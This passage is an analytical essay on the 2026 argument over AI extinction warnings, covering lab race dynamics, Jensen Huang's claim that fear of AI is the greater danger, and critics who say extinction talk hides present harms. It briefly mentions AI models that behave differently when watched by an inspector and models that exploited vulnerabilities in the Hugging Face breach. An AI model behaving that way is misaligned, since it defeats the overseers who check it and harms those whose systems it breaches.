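If the rival will race anyway, the careful lab lowers the risk from 12 to 10 percent by racing too. If the rival would stop, the careful lab should stop as well, because racing alone would raise the risk from 1 to 6 percent. So anyone who sincerely gives the labs' answer should be trying hard to arrange a joint halt. Anthropic has publicly asked for a coordinated way to slow down, and Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that it will not slow down alone. Given the table, one would expect both positions from a sincere company, but also from one that wanted to continue and knew that an agreement was unlikely.

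Most of the objections concern the bottom-right figure, the risk when both labs race. If a careful competitor makes everyone hurry, that risk might be 14 percent instead of 10, and the careful lab should then drop out whatever its rival does. Joe Benton argues along these lines in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), written about two weeks after he left. He says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, which he attributes partly to luck.

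Yoshua Bengio made the same objection in his speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He said that the companies admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution, and then plead that they are in a race, which makes the risks worse.

The history mostly supports the objectors. As Jacobin recounts, fear of dangerous AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind. Amodei later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which describes avoiding AI's dangers as a large part of its purpose. Each new lab could say that it was more careful than the last. The argument that someone responsible has to be at the front has now justified at least two new competitors, and each of them gave the others another reason to hurry. Still, the world might be in more danger without Anthropic.

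It also matters whether the rivals are as dangerous as the labs think. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. And the race may be easier to stop than the labs assume. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that AI executives may sometimes exaggerate for hype, but that they are desperate for something to defuse the race and wrongly think nothing can. He proposed restricting the supply of advanced chips, which would hurt Nvidia more than almost anyone. He argued that nobody could continue at anything like the current pace without huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them.

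On 8 October, Bengio took the argument to the labs' employees in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He called this "motivated reasoning" and said it allowed him to continue research he loved.

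His confession counts against the theory that insiders exaggerate. He minimized the danger because he wanted to continue work that he loved. People at the labs now face the same pressure, and even those who acknowledge the risk can yield to that pressure by deciding that their own presence makes things safer.

The Manhattan Project is a well-known precedent. Many scientists joined it because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany was not close to having one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason. Almost everyone else stayed. They had other reasons by then, including the war with Japan, but losing their original reason made strikingly little difference.

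Still, Bengio's advice could backfire. The employees who worry most are the most likely to follow it, and their lab will replace them with people who worry less. An engineer who makes models more capable, as Coxon did, slows the race slightly by leaving, but a researcher who finds flaws in models before release may do more good by staying, if managers act on her findings. Leaving can also make people listen, even to a fairly junior employee like Coxon, who was little known before he resigned.

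## The claim that fear of AI is the greater danger

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argues that frightening the public about AI does more harm than AI will. Coxon got people to listen, and Huang thinks they are worse off for it. This complaint is separate from his attacks on the numbers in the debate and the motives of the people who give them.

### Huang's campaign

Huang was saying this months before Coxon resigned. In January he told the podcast *No Priors* that well-respected people had "done a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world. Business Insider's *Jensen Huang says AI doomerism has 'done a lot of damage'* quotes his worry that pessimists were "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer." He was still fairly conciliatory, and the article also quotes him calling it "too simplistic" to dismiss either the pessimists or the optimists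 entirely. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, reports that by May he was accusing some chief executives of a "God complex" and saying that apocalypse warnings could create shortages of critical workers.

He made the full argument in July, when Axios interviewed him at a factory opening in Fort Worth, Texas. He called it nonsense that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs, and said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. He also asked policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict the technology because of scenarios that have not happened. He said yes when asked whether he feared that the Trump administration could overcorrect.

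After Coxon's posts, Huang spoke about the subject every few days. On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that the industry was talking up cybersecurity because it had products to sell. He then appeared at the All-In Summit, almost certainly on 14 September. 虎嗅网 gives both 14 and 15 September, but Scribner links to an Axios report on the event from the 14th and puts Huang at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco, on the 15th.

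At the summit he said that the United States could develop AI quickly, keep its lead and take safety seriously all at once, so the choice between speed and safety was a false one. He also thought AI companies should work quietly, the way people used to build companies. 虎嗅网 sees a clash of working cultures in that remark. Researchers publish their conjectures so that others can refute them, while engineers keep an untested idea inside the company until it passes testing, and would file a worry as a bug ticket rather than blog about it. That seems fair, but a bug ticket helps only if someone in the company can fix the bug, and Evan Hubinger had just said that Anthropic had no plan for the problem that worries him most.

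Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang argued in a CBS News interview that AI companies should press on despite the warnings. The network first described the interview on 18 September, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, and broadcast it two days later. "Scaring people is unnecessary. It is irresponsible," Huang said in the interview, as quoted in *There's a '0% chance' AI will end the world by 2030* (Hussein, 2026). Revell reports that he wanted the government to use existing laws rather than write new ones for AI. On 23 September he told Ezra Klein that the predictions were "hurtful," that they could scare young people out of going to college, and that alarmists should not assume they were "doing a social good."

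### The argument and its premises

Put together, these interviews contain a short argument:

1. The catastrophe that people predict will not happen.
2. Predicting it does real harm.
3. So the prediction is a greater danger than the thing predicted.

Huang has named at least five harms from fear of AI over the year: less investment in making AI safer, slower adoption that weakens America against its competitors, bad rules, young people avoiding useful careers, and what he called a "distraction" in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026).

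An argument of this form can be right. After the reactor meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, the authorities evacuated more than 150,000 people. Fukushima prefecture has since attributed over 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath, many among elderly patients, while the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation. Some of the evacuation was surely sensible, and it may have prevented some cancers, but the fear of radiation probably killed more people than the radiation did. People can say this with some confidence because scientists measured the radiation doses. No one has a comparable measurement of the danger from superintelligence, so Huang needs other support for his first premise.

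Huang's list of harms also depends on that premise more than it seems to. Slower adoption and tighter rules are harms if AI is safe, but if it isn't, they are what Coxon was asking for. Someone who believes the danger is real would therefore not withdraw the warning because of them. A shortage of doctors or less money for safety research would be bad whoever is right about extinction, and Huang's case is strongest where he sticks to harms like these.

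### The forecasts that failed

Huang supports the first premise mainly by citing the track record of the people he calls doomers, which he described to Klein as "literally horrible." Two of the failed predictions he listed at All-In deserve a closer look.

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton forecast that AI would soon outdo radiologists, and compared the profession to a coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. American radiologists have done well since. They offered a record number of training places in 2025, and 虎嗅网 reports that their average salary that year was $571,000, up 9 percent. In March 2026 the country had about 4,333 unfilled radiology posts, and employers needed 130 days on average to fill one. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images, and that he was wrong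 about the timing but not the direction.

虎嗅网 goes further, saying that the prophecy helped cause the shortage. This is the best concrete example anyone has offered of Huang's second premise. In the 1990s, between 5 and 7 percent of American medical graduates applied to radiology, but by 2015 only 3.8 percent did, the lowest share in 25 years. Hinton then made his remark, an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* made a similar prediction, and students sensibly chose other specialties. Meanwhile, the number of scans rose 31 percent between early 2018 and early 2024.

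However, the dates don't fit very well, since the low point came a year before Hinton spoke. The shortage also had a second cause, a 1997 law that froze the number of residency places and that Congress did not loosen until 2021. With places fixed, fewer applicants means fewer radiologists only if some places stay empty. Hinton may have put off some good students, but the freeze and rising demand could have produced most of the shortage without him.

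Hinton's 2016 prediction is also an odd example of failed doom-saying, because he was not yet warning about extinction. He was enthusiastic about his own technology and overestimated what it would soon do in hospitals, a mistake that an optimist selling AI chips could make just as easily.

The forecast about code has held up better. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. It wasn't, but Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. The prediction came true about a year late at Anthropic, which makes the tool, and other firms are presumably behind. Planning on Amodei's date would have been a serious mistake, though a smaller one than assuming the change would never come.

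The rest of the list is a mixture:

| Prediction on Huang's list | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI will replace radiologists within five years (2016) | Failed; the US is short of radiologists |
| AI will write 90% of code within 3 to 12 months | Late; Anthropic passed that level in September 2026 |
| Half of entry-level jobs will disappear within 6 to 9 months | Failed as Huang states it |
| GPT-2 is too dangerous to release | OpenAI released it in full nine months later, without disaster |
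| Llama 3 is too dangerous to release | Meta released it in 2024, without disaster |

The best-known forecast about entry-level jobs is again Amodei's, and in May 2025 he said it would come true within one to five years. If Huang meant that forecast, he considerably shortened its deadline, which is 2030. In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce large amounts of fake text. It released that version after watching how people used the smaller ones. OpenAI was taking a precaution, which turned out to be unnecessary, rather than making a prediction.

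These forecasts show that people in AI are often too sure about dates, which is a good reason to distrust Coxon's "by the end of the decade." But none of them is a prediction of extinction, and they are much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Huang also picked only forecasts that were too early. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard in mathematics, and a list of errors like that one would look just as bad for the skeptics.

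虎嗅网 defends Huang's judgment on different grounds. It argues that a prophet loses nothing by being wrong, while the people who believed him suffer the consequences, as medical students did with Hinton's forecast. Huang has to turn his forecasts into orders for chips and memory, so he suffers in the market at once if he is mistaken. But this is true only of his forecasts about chip demand. In January 2025 he said that very useful quantum computers were probably 15 to 30 years away, and several companies that make them lost around 40 percent of their market value the next day. Two months later, after their shareholders had taken the loss, he invited the companies' executives on stage to explain why he was wrong. Huang likewise risks no more with his forecast about the end of the world than Hinton does with his.

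### Has fear cost anything?

There is no clear sign that extinction warnings have scared off investors, although Hinton has been giving his since 2023. 虎嗅网 puts venture funding for AI companies at $400 billion over the six months before the summit, and Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion earlier in the year. Anthropic has had no trouble raising money, even though its staff talk the most openly of any AI company's about AI killing everyone. Investors might have put in even more without the warnings, but an effect that small would hardly make fear the greater danger.

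Huang's January claim, which was about investment that makes AI safer, was narrower and is harder to check. But his own company, Nvidia, is a counterexample. It launched its safety platform for AI agents at the height of the alarm, presumably expecting worried customers to buy it.

Public opposition has held up a good deal of AI investment, but mostly for reasons other than fear of AI. Lichtenberg cites Data Center Watch's count of at least 75 data center projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new sites. All this happened before Coxon posted the warning, and polls at the time showed people worrying about their electricity bills.

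| Worry | Share of Americans | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers will raise electricity rates | 77% | Reuters/Ipsos, 2026 |
| Opposed to a data center in their area | 71% or more | Gallup and Economist/YouGov, 2026 |
| AI will put too many people out of work for good | 71% | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 |
| AI will end the human race | 43% | YouGov, 2025 |

The pollsters asked different questions at different times, so the gaps between the rows are only approximate. Although 43 percent is a lot of people, telling a pollster that you are concerned about extinction takes no effort, whereas people turn up to planning meetings about data centers. Lichtenberg's dates also suggest that data centers drive the backlash more than fear of extinction does. Hinton's resignation from Google in 2023 produced no such backlash, and three separate polling and tracking groups found that opinion on data centers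 turned in February and March 2026. Lowering Americans' power bills would probably do more to make them like AI than silencing Anthropic's safety team.

Use of AI at work has also grown despite widespread concern about the technology. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and has stayed at about half. Over roughly the same period, Gallup found that the share of American employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year nearly doubled, from 21 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025.

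The evidence on careers is more favorable to Huang. In a survey by the Computing Research Association in the fall of 2025, 62 percent of the university computing departments that replied said their undergraduate enrollment had fallen. American undergraduate enrollment as a whole rose slightly that fall, so students seem to be avoiding computing in particular because they expect AI to take the jobs, an expectation supported by a weak market for junior programmers. If so, the warning that AI will take jobs has changed what young people study. Huang tends to treat that warning and the warning about extinction as one message, but only the warning about jobs gives students a particular reason to choose a field like nursing over software.

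The remaining harm is bad rules, which are directly linked to extinction talk. The Next Web lists the bills that politicians brought up within days of Coxon's posts, including the FRONTIER Act, which would set up oversight of advanced models, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced development until safety rules existed. Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), so any damage such rules might do was still ahead. Whether the rules would be bad depends on what they would prevent.

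### If the first premise is wrong

So the second premise is partly true, and the harms are so far modest or hard to pin on extinction talk in particular. Could they still outweigh the danger? Leaving aside everything but lives, a warning is worth giving when

d × N > H,

where d is the amount by which the warning reduces the probability of extinction, N is the number of people who would die, and H is the number of deaths that the warning itself causes, for example by delaying a medicine. If extinction is impossible, d is zero, because nobody can reduce a probability below zero. Then a single death would be enough to make the warning a mistake. This is why Huang's "0% chance" matters so much to his argument. With it, he hardly needs to show that the harms are large.

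Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent and that all the warnings together remove a hundredth of that risk. With 8 billion people alive, the warnings would save 80,000 lives on average. If the risk were Hubinger's 10 percent and the warnings again removed a hundredth of it, they would save 8 million.

With the smaller figure, Huang's argument could still hold. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so if AI were going to end malaria and public fear delayed that by two months, about 100,000 more people would die. His conclusion therefore requires the risk to be very small, though not necessarily zero, or the warnings to be useless at reducing it. He could try to defend either claim, but he has not estimated the harm of the warnings or the good they might do. At anything near Hubinger's figure, the harms he lists are far too small to support his conclusion.

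Huang partly concedes this. Ruberry reports that he told Klein that if the labs insist they can't control their products, "we have to shut the labs down." That goes well beyond what Coxon proposed. Huang presumably meant it as a challenge, expecting the labs to back off, but some of their staff had already come close to meeting his condition. Samuel Marks had written that developers can only nudge their models toward better behavior, and OpenAI's chief scientist had written that no lab had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Hubinger does rate the risk from present models as low, so these researchers are not saying that today's products are out of control. But once Huang accepts that an uncontrollable AI would justify closing the labs, he and Coxon are arguing about whether the labs can control what they are building next, and the harm done by scary interviews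 is mostly irrelevant to that question.

### Fei-Fei Li's position

Reports often group Fei-Fei Li with Huang, and she does share some of his worries. Li is the Stanford computer scientist who built ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. In August, three weeks before Coxon resigned, she made an argument very close to Huang's second premise. She told Bloomberg that a backlash in the United States threatened technological progress around the world, and that everyone would lose if America could not show a positive path for AI, according to PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI* (2026).

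Huang wants the alarmists to stop talking, but Li put part of the responsibility on the technology world, and on scientists and teachers like herself, for communicating badly with the public, 凤凰网 reports. In NetEase's account of the same interview, she said Silicon Valley should examine itself.

She spoke again on Bloomberg Television on 22 September, two weeks after Coxon's posts. 凤凰网 printed her answers in Chinese, so the English quotations here are translated back and may not match her exact words. She said that any existential risk from AI ultimately depends on how people choose to develop, govern and use it, and compared AI with electricity, the steam engine and modern transport. She said, "We must keep control" ("我们必须掌握控制权"), and added that AI "is not about AI, but about people," and about their dignity, autonomy and responsibility.

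This does not amount to a zero percent chance, because if the risk depends on human choices, bad choices could bring it about. Coxon could agree with this, since he was asking people to choose differently. He and she disagree about how much choice people will have left. A steam engine can explode, but it can't notice that an inspector is watching, as an AI system might. If the premise about people failing to notice or correct a misaligned system is right, then "we must keep control" describes the problem without solving it.

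Li also disagrees with Huang about the remedy. She said that companies' own researchers can assess a single model, but that this cannot replace wider standards. She thought it very important that independent institutions and academia set the benchmarks, with industry and government sharing the responsibility. Huang also wants outside auditors, but he told CBS that existing laws were enough, while Li would give the public sector a much larger role.

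Two more interviews with Li appeared in October. In one, for the Hoover Institution, she said that rising productivity does not automatically spread wealth and opportunity, and that what pained her most was seeing schoolteachers and university teachers left behind, 虎嗅网 reports. In the other, she preferred to say that AI will enhance people, not "replace" them, according to 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026). Li recorded both before the chipmaker AMD announced on 28 September that it was buying her company, World Labs, for about $8.2 billion, and possibly before Coxon resigned, so neither is good evidence of how she reacted to him. Both do fit the older view she gave in an undated Stanford HAI interview, *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, that AI's present risks worry her more than distant ones.

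The AMD deal gives her an interest much like Huang's, since AMD also sells AI chips, but she had held these opinions for years before it. Her change of mind about weapons is more awkward. In 2018 she said that weaponizing AI went against her principles, but in November 2026 she said on Walter Isaacson's podcast that war has always used the latest tools (Gioino, 2026, *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*). She may well be right about war, but if armies will use AI whatever anyone's principles are, the claim that the risk depends on human choices is less reassuring.

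### The White House and the Pentagon

President Trump took Huang's side when he phoned him on stage at All-In. A staff member held a microphone to the phone, and several thousand people heard Trump call the past week's talk of doom a hoax. Huang added that robots were not going to take over the world.

The two men's claims differed somewhat. Trump's claim of a hoax implies that someone is lying, whereas Huang, on that same stage, had praised Coxon's courage and said people should take the issues he raised seriously. Trump offered no argument that the catastrophe will not happen, so his call added political weight but no evidence to Huang's first premise.

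In his speech to the UN General Assembly in New York on 22 September, Trump again dismissed the existential threat as a hoax and said that AI development had to continue at full speed, 凤凰网 reports. Amodei and Sam Altman were due to discuss AI safety at the Security Council the next day. On 21 September, several members of the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, including an executive at Google DeepMind, called talk of doom inadvisable, according to an AFP story in the Chinese press. They were speaking for themselves, not for the panel.

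Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a similar argument before the president did. On 10 September he warned against getting caught up in a "doom loop" and said that Coxon had gathered everybody's existing fears in "one well-written tweet," The Next Web reports. A doom loop would mean people frightening one another without new information, which is a reasonable suspicion about a post with 150 million views. It is less reasonable about Coxon's colleagues, who had been worried for years and had seen the models for themselves. Michael is also confident that markets and cooperation can mitigate the harms, so he at least accepts that some exist.

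Michael's own department is a poor example of fear slowing adoption. He told reporters that it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month, but the move followed its dispute with the company over military use.

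## The claim that extinction talk hides present harms

Many critics on the left argue that talk of extinction keeps people from opposing what AI is already doing. Their complaint is nearly the opposite of Huang's, who thinks such talk turns people against AI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writes that the choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines" while tech executives get rich.

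This complaint can mean that companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms, or that the talk distracts people whatever the companies intend. The two claims need separate evidence. Companies could try to distract people and fail, and Coxon could be entirely sincere and still have displaced a front-page story about chatbots and children.

### Is it deliberate?

Four months before Coxon resigned, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that AI companies were "saying 'look over here'" so that people would overlook environmental destruction and exploited labor, as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Two weeks after Coxon's posts, Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) described the threat of an AI apocalypse as a means of misdirecting "both opposition and regulation."

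Timnit Gebru gives the most detailed account of how extinction talk could hide present harms. A computer scientist, she co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she lost her job over a paper on the risks of language models, though Google said she had resigned. In October she told the Chinese news site The Paper that the usual story of the Hugging Face breach is absurd. Like Melanie Mitchell, she blames OpenAI's poor security, and she adds that the models exploited vulnerabilities because the company had trained them to. A headline about a superpowerful model on the loose makes OpenAI look formidable, when one about a missing network barrier would make it look incompetent.

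Gebru thinks extinction talk also helps AI companies in Washington. In the Democracy Now! interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused them of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. Two days earlier, on 29 September, Trump had signed voluntary safety standards with executives including Amodei and Huang (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Gebru told The Paper that the ceremony looked like a performance and gave the companies what they wanted.

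Voluntary standards fit her theory, but extinction talk probably didn't produce them. Trump had called that talk a hoax a week before the signing, and he had been dismantling federal AI rules since his first day back in office, when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Gebru also worries that companies will blame their chatbots for what the chatbots tell people. Air Canada already did so in 2024, when it argued, in effect, that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and made the airline pay. The excuse may persuade the press more than the courts, and a company that has publicly warned of losing control of its models should find it harder to argue that the damage was unforeseeable.

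*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds little in the companies' behavior to suggest a deliberate distraction. Their recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, and OpenAI's agreements restrict discussion of all harms, not only present ones. The paper accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms.

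One of Gebru's own stories is some evidence that fears of extinction are sincere. In Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She thinks such fears come from privilege, and she suspects that stock listings and defense contracts have since amplified them. But Musk gave that answer years before ChatGPT, when AI was causing much less harm for him to distract people from.

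### The harms the critics name

Branko Marcetic's argument in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. He thinks people should investigate rogue agents and worry about superintelligence, but he argues that fixating on them makes people forget the harm AI does now because it is "flawed, error-ridden technology." Albergotti makes a similar argument from the political center in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026), warning that people who blindly believe the advocates will miss some real risks.

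| Critic | Present harms named |
|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Data centers' effects on the environment and water; unreliable models in high-stakes uses; use of writers' and artists' work without permission; addiction and other harm to children |
| Branko Marcetic | False intelligence and bad targeting in war; premature use in health care; students who stop learning |
| Reed Albergotti | Economic or social destabilization as AI changes how people work and communicate |

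Gebru's complaint about creative work is partly right. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but had no right to build a library from more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The authors' lawyers called the settlement the largest copyright recovery ever reported, and newspapers around the world covered it, which is hard to reconcile with Gebru's statement to The Paper that nobody is discussing data theft.

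Marcetic's claim about education is less precise. He says students have turned en masse to AI to write their essays and do their assignments for them, and that 95 percent now do this. The article he links to is about students using AI with assignments, which could mean asking it to explain a concept rather than having it write the essay. In a 2025 Higher Education Policy Institute survey of British undergraduates, 88 percent had used generative AI for assessed work, but only 18 percent had put its text directly into that work. Relying on AI for explanations may still weaken students' thinking.

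Marcetic's military examples are more serious. He cites Bloomberg's reporting that, before a strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls, US Central Command staff cut target selection from hours to minutes by feeding intelligence into Maven, an AI tool from Palantir, and assumed it would catch any errors. He also cites a 2024 investigation of the war in Gaza by +972 Magazine. Its sources in Israeli intelligence said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often took about 20 seconds to approve a target. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. In both accounts, people relied on a machine's judgment that they should have checked, so Marcetic's description of AI as "directly responsible" understates their responsibility.

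Albergotti's worry about the economy has mixed support. In August 2025, Stanford economists used payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Two months later, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the American labor market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. These findings, which predate the AI agents of 2026, can both be true because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce.

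### The Chinese ship

Marcetic opens with a case that CNN reported on 18 September. In the spring, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely said the cargo included components of a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to board the ship, and planes were already in the air when officials looked into the report and called off the operation. One of CNN's anonymous sources said AI "almost started a war." Gebru repeats this as fact, but it is one person's judgment about a boarding that never happened.

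Gebru thinks such cases connect extinction talk directly to present harm. She argues that people who hear that AI companies are building a "machine god" come to trust the companies' products in settings where errors can kill. If she is right, such talk is worse than a distraction because it helps cause the harm.

The ship is weak evidence that extinction talk hides present harms. Coxon had not yet posted anything, though industry leaders had been talking about extinction for years. CNN blamed young analysts' excessive trust in AI and the Pentagon's aggressive adoption of it under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Pentagon's technology chief has since dismissed the extinction warnings as a "doom loop." The Pentagon therefore seems more likely to have believed the industry's promises about AI than its warnings.

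The two kinds of danger also overlap in this case. Marcetic points out that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear and threaten human survival. The position paper *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly suggests that AI far short of superintelligence could affect the risk of extinction from other sources. A rule against unchecked chatbot output in military intelligence would therefore serve people on both sides of the argument.

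### People who worry about both

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, yet he still ranks extinction as the greater danger. His case is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of extinction blinds people to other harms. Gebru could fairly answer that one researcher's decision is weak evidence of where the industry's money and attention go. But his decision does show that a person can rank a harm second without ignoring it, a distinction the critics tend to miss.

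The journalist Kelsey Piper replies that AI that improved itself would make the present harms worse. Her argument is convincing for jobs, surveillance and weapons, where the harm grows with what the system can do. A machine that can replace a junior programmer today could replace the programmer's manager after a few rounds of improvement. Piper's argument is less convincing for harms that come from unreliability, because a better model might not have made up the ship's cargo.

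Some writers on the left reject the choice between worrying about extinction and addressing present harms. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, draws two lessons from recent reports of AI's destructive power: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, flatly denies that AI will exterminate humanity, but he thinks the idea may help fuel the movement against big tech.

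One such recruit may be Wynd Kaufmyn, an engineer and professor believed to be the first person jailed for protesting AI development. Speaking to Democracy Now! from jail in August, she blamed AI for surveillance, lost jobs and suicides, and in the same statement called it a risk to all of humanity.

### Testing readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on ordinary readers. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that Hoes and Gilardi recorded their plan before collecting the data, so they could not choose a favorable analysis afterward.

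Participants read news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much participants worried about different risks. If extinction talk distracts from present harms, those who read about catastrophe should have worried less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

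Participants who read the catastrophe headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read.

A finding of no effect means little if the study could not have detected one. If each experiment had a third of the participants and divided them evenly among the three kinds of headline, each group had about 1,200 people. Groups of that size would usually reveal a drop of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The experiments could have missed a smaller distraction, but not one large enough to justify the critics' language.

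The result also went against the researchers' apparent sympathies. Hoes announced it by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom." *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses annoyance at that phrase. In economics, two goods are substitutes if having more of one makes people want less of the other, as with butter and margarine, and complements if demand for them rises together, as with printers and ink. The experiments rule out a large substitution effect, but they don't show that the worries are complements, since concern about immediate harms didn't rise either. Gilardi concluded more modestly, in the University of Zurich's press release, that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

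Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) later reached a related result from the perspective of campaigners. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see themselves in the story. In their message tests, public concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, a company that talked about extinction to distract the public from jobs would be choosing a topic that raises less concern.

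### Newsrooms and legislatures

Neither study can show what happens in institutions. A survey respondent can be very worried about ten things at once, but a newspaper has only so many reporters and a committee only so many hearing days. Readers may care as much as ever about biased software while editors stop assigning stories about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas leave documented harms less visible.

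It's easy to measure this badly. Suppose newspapers publish T stories about AI in a week and a share s of them concern extinction. The number about everything else is

N = T × (1 − s).

In an invented example, the press runs 100 stories on the dangers of AI, 10 about extinction and 90 about present harms. A sensational resignation then raises the total to 300 and extinction's share to 60 percent, which leaves 120 stories about present harms. Their share of the coverage has fallen from 90 percent to 40 percent, even though their number has risen by a third. Critics who feel that extinction is all anyone talks about may be noticing the share, but the number matters more to someone hoping to expose a harm.

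Marcetic's own links suggest that newsrooms kept covering other subjects. CNN published the ship story ten days after Coxon's posts. The New York Times and the Washington Post ran articles on AI's effects on students and universities on 15 and 22 September, at the height of the extinction debate. Three articles can't show how many others editors turned down, but they show that present harms stayed in the news during the debate.

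The evidence from Congress supports the critics better. The FRONTIER Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act got the most attention after Coxon's posts, and neither is mainly about copyright, classrooms or the use of chatbots in targeting. Extinction talk has clearly influenced which AI bills politicians mention first.

It is harder to say whether extinction talk has displaced attention to present harms. In May, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, criticized Senator Sanders for hosting a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI." But Sanders had published a report on AI and job losses in October 2025 and called for a halt to new data centers that December. He seems to have added extinction to his existing complaints about AI. If he now spends less time on jobs, his hearings and bills over the next year should show it.

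In the autumn of 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed another that requires companion chatbots to have safeguards against suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. The legislature had passed both within days of each other, so attention to catastrophic risks did not stop it from acting on a present harm.

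Congress was also doing little about AI's present harms that extinction talk could have displaced. Its main law on such a harm before Coxon's warning was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Bills on privacy and biased algorithms had been failing since well before most members had heard of superintelligence.

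## Capitalism as the real misalignment

Most left-wing critics of the warning contrast talk of extinction with the harm AI is already doing. Nick Couldry, an emeritus professor of media and social theory at the London School of Economics, blames both on capitalism. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (12 November 2026), he writes that the fears behind Coxon's resignation and David Robinson's from OpenAI "were not hype." He considers them symptoms of the disease of capitalism.

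### Couldry's argument

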